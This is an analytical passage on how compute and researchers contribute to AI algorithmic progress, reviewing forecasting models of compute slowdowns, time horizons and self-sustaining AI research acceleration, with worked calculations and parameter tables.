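Past data are hard to interpret because companies choose their staff and compute together. Cunningham and colleagues propose that laboratories give teams random amounts of each. To lower the cost, they suggest using AI agents in place of the extra staff. An even cheaper option they suggest is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

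Estimating σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, requires knowing how much faster progress gets when both inputs double, because this shows how much teams duplicate each other's work. Suppose that doubling staff alone speeds up progress by 15%, and that the two inputs have equal weights. Then σ is 0.5 if doubling both makes progress 1.41 times as fast, but about 0.18 if doubling both makes it twice as fast.

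Doubling the staff is also a weak test. If there is no duplication, it would speed up progress 1.33-fold at a σ of 0.5 and 1.47-fold at 2.58, and chance variation could easily hide that difference unless many teams took part. Ten times the staff would speed up progress 1.8-fold or 4.6-fold, respectively. Few laboratories could hire that many people for an experiment. Laboratories could run ten times as many AI agents instead, but the result would then apply to agents, with their present weaknesses, and not to human researchers.

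A laboratory could test which unit of compute is right by giving two groups of teams the same number of operations but limiting the size of each run in one group. If only the number of operations matters, both groups should progress equally fast. If research needs experiments near the frontier, the limited group should fall behind.

OpenAI came close to running this test by accident. In August 2026, it restricted work on its Astra model to more secure systems after early signs that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI reports that over the following week, compute for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models, its most advanced, fell by 59%, while compute for other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the drop, so total operations barely changed. However, OpenAI reported where the compute went but not how fast researchers found improvements, and a week spent adapting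 to new security rules would be a poor sample of normal research.

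## Forecasting models and what a compute slowdown does to them

Nobody has cleanly tested how much AI research depends on compute, so forecasters have to assume an answer. Their assumption has little effect on their forecasts until compute growth slows.

### Counting insights

The Median Group, a small research organisation, built an interactive model of when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can) might arrive. In the model, progress is an accumulation of insights, meaning advances in understanding that let machines do more with the same resources. The model uses past insights and their dates as data and leaves out compute. The group argues that compute is expensive and finite, so allocating it well won't be enough to keep AI advancing.

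A forecast of this kind also needs an assumption about how many insights are still missing, which a list of past ones can't supply. Suppose researchers have found n insights so far, and a forecaster assumes that the total needed, N, follows a Pareto distribution:

P(N > m·n) = m^(−a)

Here m is any number above 1, and a higher a means that fewer insights are probably missing. If a is 1, there is an even chance that N is more than twice n. If the first n insights took 70 years and the pace stays the same, the median date for AGI is another 70 years away. If a is 2, it is 29 years away. Both forecasts use the same list of insights, so the result depends heavily on the assumed distribution.

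The forecast depends more on the dates of the insights than on how many are listed. Someone who also counts minor insights, and so lists twice as many, gets the same forecast if the extra ones have the same spread of dates. If recent insights seem to arrive at twice the average rate, extrapolating that rate halves the predicted wait, but it is hard to tell which recent papers will still look important in 20 years. A simple count also gives the Transformer the same weight as a modest refinement.

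A forecasting model that leaves out compute predicts that a compute slowdown would have no effect. That prediction would be right only if researchers could find insights just as fast without more compute to test them, and if those insights were just as useful in smaller training runs.

### Software that responds to spending

Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, centres on effective compute and models hardware and software as improving with research spending. Davidson asks how much effective compute it would take to train AI that could automate every task, and how much less would suffice for the easier ones. The gap between these two amounts determines how gradual automation is.

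Epoch AI adopted the idea of this gap in *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could affect the world economy. In its software equation, efficiency S starts at 1 in 2025 and grows at the rate

g_S = θ·S^(−φ)·I^λ

where I is annual spending on software research in dollars and θ is a constant. This is the idea production function with money in place of research effort, and φ has the role that β had there.

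| Parameter | Default | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| λ, exponent on spending | 0.14 | 0.4 (from Stockfish) × 0.35 |
| φ, how fast ideas get harder to find | 0.32 | 0.4 ÷ returns to research of 1.25 |
| I, initial spending | $5 billion a year | 50,000 researchers at $100,000 each |
| g_S, initial growth | 70% a year | Past algorithmic progress |

Epoch AI sets λ, the exponent on research spending, to 0.14, but calculates φ using 0.4, the exponent on research labour. The two exponents are consistent because Epoch AI assumes that 1% more spending buys only 0.35% more research labour, and 0.4 × 0.35 is 0.14. Measuring effort in money instead of labour doesn't change how fast ideas get harder to find, so φ is 0.32 either way.

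The published table of parameters contains a separate mistake. It gives 0.0625 as the default for λ and 0.14 as the bottom of its range, but the two figures appear to be swapped. With λ at 0.14 and the published θ of 0.0307, efficiency initially grows by 70% a year, as intended. It would initially grow by 12% a year with λ at 0.0625, and by more than 20,000% with λ at 0.4.

In the long run, efficiency grows by λ/φ percent, or 0.44%, for each 1% growth in spending. Spending would therefore have to grow about fivefold a year to sustain the initial pace. If spending stayed at $5 billion, efficiency would rise about tenfold in five years, compared with 33-fold at the initial pace. Epoch AI also caps efficiency at 10,000 times its 2025 level, which lowers the tenfold rise to about eightfold.

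The definition of spending obscures the split between ideas and inputs. The initial $5 billion covers only researchers' pay, though OpenAI alone spent about that much on research compute in 2024. Because the equation treats money as the only input to software research, it can't show what happens when a laboratory can afford more researchers but can't get more chips.

### Five years without more compute

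A worked example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose training compute has grown 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so that effective compute has grown 13.5-fold. Let C be compute and A efficiency, both starting at 1. Three rules fit this history exactly:

A = 3^t

A = 3^(t/2)·C^0.365

A = C^0.73

In the first rule, efficiency depends only on time, and in the third only on compute. The exponent 0.73 is ln(3)/ln(4.5), which makes efficiency triple whenever compute grows 4.5-fold. The second rule attributes half of the logarithmic growth in efficiency to each. The table shows how many times larger effective compute becomes over the next five years:

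| Efficiency depends on | Compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year | Compute growth halves | Compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 448,000 | 10,400 | 243 |
| Half time, half compute | 448,000 | 2,600 | 16 |
| Compute | 448,000 | 670 | 1 |

Under the first rule, effective compute grows as much during a five-year freeze as it would in about two years on the old trend. Under the second, it grows by about one year's worth, and under the third it doesn't grow at all.

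The third rule is best understood as a description of the long run. Researchers whose compute stops growing still have the compute they had before, and they can go on finding improvements, though more slowly as ideas get harder to find. If returns to research are 1 and all research effort stops growing along with compute, the idea production function gives

A = (1 + β·ln(3)·t)^(1/β)

After five years, efficiency has risen 14-fold if β is 0.5 and 6.5-fold if β is 1. The second rule gives 16-fold, so it is a fair guess for a short freeze, even for someone who thinks research effort drives all progress. It is a poor guess for a long freeze because after 20 years it gives a 59,000-fold gain, while the idea production function gives 144-fold if β is 0.5.

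The rules also lead to very different dates. By default, *GATE* requires 10^36.5 effective FLOP to automate every task, about 11 orders of magnitude more than the largest training run at the start of 2025. At 13.5-fold growth a year, developers would close the gap in just under ten years. If compute had frozen in 2025 and efficiency had kept tripling every year, closing it would take 23 years, but the model's ceiling on software would prevent efficiency from rising that far. This calculation ignores inference compute, which can replace some training compute in the model, but not nearly enough to change that conclusion.

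### Slower growth and longer time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues base their forecast on the third rule. In their model, the time horizon grows at the rate

g_horizon = γ·(g_C + r·g_E)

where g_C and g_E are the growth rates of training and experimental compute, r is the returns to research, and γ is the elasticity of time horizon to training compute. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, the growth of the time horizon is simply a constant multiple of that rate. Neither human nor AI researchers appear in the equation, so it rules out a runaway acceleration driven by software alone. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this, and say the forecast applies only until such an acceleration begins.

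The compute forecast starts with an estimate of OpenAI's research and development compute for 2018 to 2025, based on the company's tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For the years up to 2030, it uses OpenAI's own spending projections, as reported by *The Information*. It assumes that spending keeps growing at the 2029–2030 rate after that, and that compute per dollar keeps improving at its past rate. Under these assumptions, compute growth stays close to its past rate until 2028 and then slows.

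As a result, AI agents reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they reach it seven years later than they would if the trend continued. The delay is longer because the 80% time horizon starts out shorter, so more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown begins. For example, if the doubling time rises from 7 months to 14, a milestone two doublings away when the slowdown begins arrives 14 months late, and one six doublings away arrives 42 months late.

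The evidence supports only part of the model. Comparing models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families gives roughly straight lines on logarithmic scales, which helps establish γ. But this comparison can't show where new algorithms come from, since methods don't vary within a family. The predicted 50% slowdown depends on the assumption that experimental compute drives algorithmic progress. If efficiency instead grew 3.5-fold a year regardless of compute, halving the growth of compute from 4.5-fold a year would slow the time horizon's growth by only 27%.

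Adding human researchers to the model changes the forecast little. When Whitfill and colleagues gave labour two thirds of the weight in research effort and assumed staff grew 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth still slowed the growth of the time horizon by about 45%. One reason is that training compute raises the time horizon directly, regardless of research. Another is that staff grow much more slowly than compute, so they contribute less to past progress than their weight suggests.

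Diminishing returns to training compute matter more. The lines for the two families level off slightly at the top, and when Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay in reaching a one-week time horizon at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven. The delay grows because a compute shortage slows progress more when each further doubling of the time horizon takes more compute. But the evidence for the longer delay is weak, because the curvature comes from only two families.

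The forecast also assumes that algorithmic progress adjusts immediately to slower compute growth. Whitfill and colleagues argue that the adjustment takes only months while inputs grow so fast, but it would take longer in a severe slowdown. In the frozen-compute example with β at 1, the growth rate of efficiency takes 11 months to fall by half and almost two more years to halve again. Slower adjustment would shorten the delays somewhat, at least for the first milestones after a slowdown.

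### When AI feeds back into research

AI systems that do research could offset a compute slowdown. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this would lead to self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour or compute. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Their condition is

r·e·k > 1

Here r is again the returns to research, e is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point, and k is the number of ECI points gained when the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency rises by one.

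They set r to 1 and k to 6.5, so e has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Suppose a company's models gain one point and this makes its research 15% more productive. Efficiency eventually rises by about 15% too, which adds 6.5 × 0.15, or roughly one more point. With a larger productivity gain, each round of improvement would be bigger than the last, and with a smaller one the rounds would shrink. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to reach this threshold.

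The estimate of actual productivity gains is much rougher. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is 9% per point, well below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The figure also came from a survey about another model, Claude Mythos Preview, and describes people's productivity, which is only one part of research effort.

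However, the gain per point is probably rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average since early 2025 may understate the current value. Two of the paper's nine economists, writing for METR (2026), describe the calibration as very loose and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The threshold also depends on the estimated split between ideas and inputs. Since r is the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, the condition can be rewritten as

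e > (growth of research effort)/(ECI points a year from better methods)

If efficiency triples each year, better methods contribute 6.5 × ln(3), or 7.1 points a year. Compute growing 4.5-fold a year would add 9.8 points with the same k of 6.5. The predicted total is about 17 points a year, but Epoch AI has measured only 14 a year since September 2024. If the compute figure is right, better methods contribute only about 4.2 points a year, and the threshold rises to 26%.

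This check also limits how far the threshold could fall. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, as in Ho's best guess, the threshold would be 7%, below the estimated gain of 9%. But better methods alone would then add 15 points a year, more than the entire observed rise. A forecaster who assumes tenfold growth therefore also needs a lower k, which raises the threshold again. The k estimate of 6.5 may well be too high, because it comes from a regression across models that leaves out their release dates.

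Scale dependence would make acceleration harder. Cunningham and colleagues estimate k from the effect of training compute and assume that better algorithms have the same effect. In the extreme case of min(A, T)·T, better algorithms add nothing once A reaches T, so no gain in research productivity would be enough for acceleration. In a milder case, efficiency grows only 1.5-fold a year when compute is held at a small scale, a figure they take from the MIT ablation experiments. Using that rate for r raises the threshold to 42%.

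Feedback too weak to sustain an acceleration can still partly offset the effect of a compute freeze. With a gain of 9% per point, r·e·k is 0.56. In the frozen-compute example, with β at 0.5, efficiency would then rise 37-fold in five years instead of 14-fold. With β at 1, it would rise 16-fold instead of 6.5-fold. These figures assume that AI researchers can make progress without more experimental compute. If they can't, the benefit would be smaller.

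### Efficiency and capability

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli argues that a self-sustaining acceleration with fixed compute and staff requires both AI's capability and its efficiency to improve fast enough. In this model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a unit of inference compute produces on those tasks. A single measure of AI's help obscures these two separate requirements.

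Improving efficiency alone eventually makes human researchers the bottleneck. Tadepalli assumes an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited AI labour can raise research effort only about sixfold. If it can do 90% of them, the limit is about 370-fold. Improving capability alone also fails, because the same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less AI labour.

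The two conditions are

efficiency returns = g_ν/g_R > 1

capability returns = g_α/((1 − σ)·g_R) > 1

where g_ν is the growth rate of efficiency, g_R is the growth rate of research effort, g_α is the rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution.

Efficiency grows by 0.92 a year in logarithmic terms and research staff by 0.86, so the efficiency returns are 1.07, which only just meets the condition. The 0.92 is a weighted average that gives half the weight to falling inference prices and a sixth to each of three estimates based on training.

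No one has a complete list of research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from time horizons. The calculation assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software, based on Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of the split. With each doubling, AI automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The resulting capability returns are about 3.5, well above the threshold.

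The 60% figure depends on how much research work consists of long tasks. Tadepalli estimates it from METR's test tasks, only 15 of which took people more than four hours. Fitting the same formula to tasks longer than one hour lowers the capability returns to about 1.4. The value of σ is equally indirect. It comes from *GATE*, where Epoch AI based it on estimates for whole economies, not AI research. The very different results in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* don't help much, because they concern experimental compute rather than inference.

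Tadepalli then drew all six inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an acceleration, since the ranges represent only the spread of published evidence. A more robust result is that efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the draws.

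The pace of efficiency growth is also the largest source of uncertainty about whether both conditions hold. Learning its true value would remove 45% of that uncertainty, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth met both conditions, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

These results seem more favourable to acceleration than those of Cunningham and colleagues, who estimate how much AI has recently helped with research. Tadepalli instead asks whether progress would eventually accelerate if capability and efficiency kept responding to research effort as they have so far. Progress could therefore accelerate later even if it is not accelerating now.

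The efficiency condition is much harder to meet if research also needs experiments, which Tadepalli's model leaves out. If experimental compute has two thirds of the weight in past research effort, the growth of that effort rises from 0.86 to about 1.15 a year, and the efficiency returns fall to 0.80. During a compute freeze, extra AI labour would then contribute only through the remaining third of the weight, so doubling it would raise efficiency by about 20%, far short of the doubling needed to keep progress from slowing.
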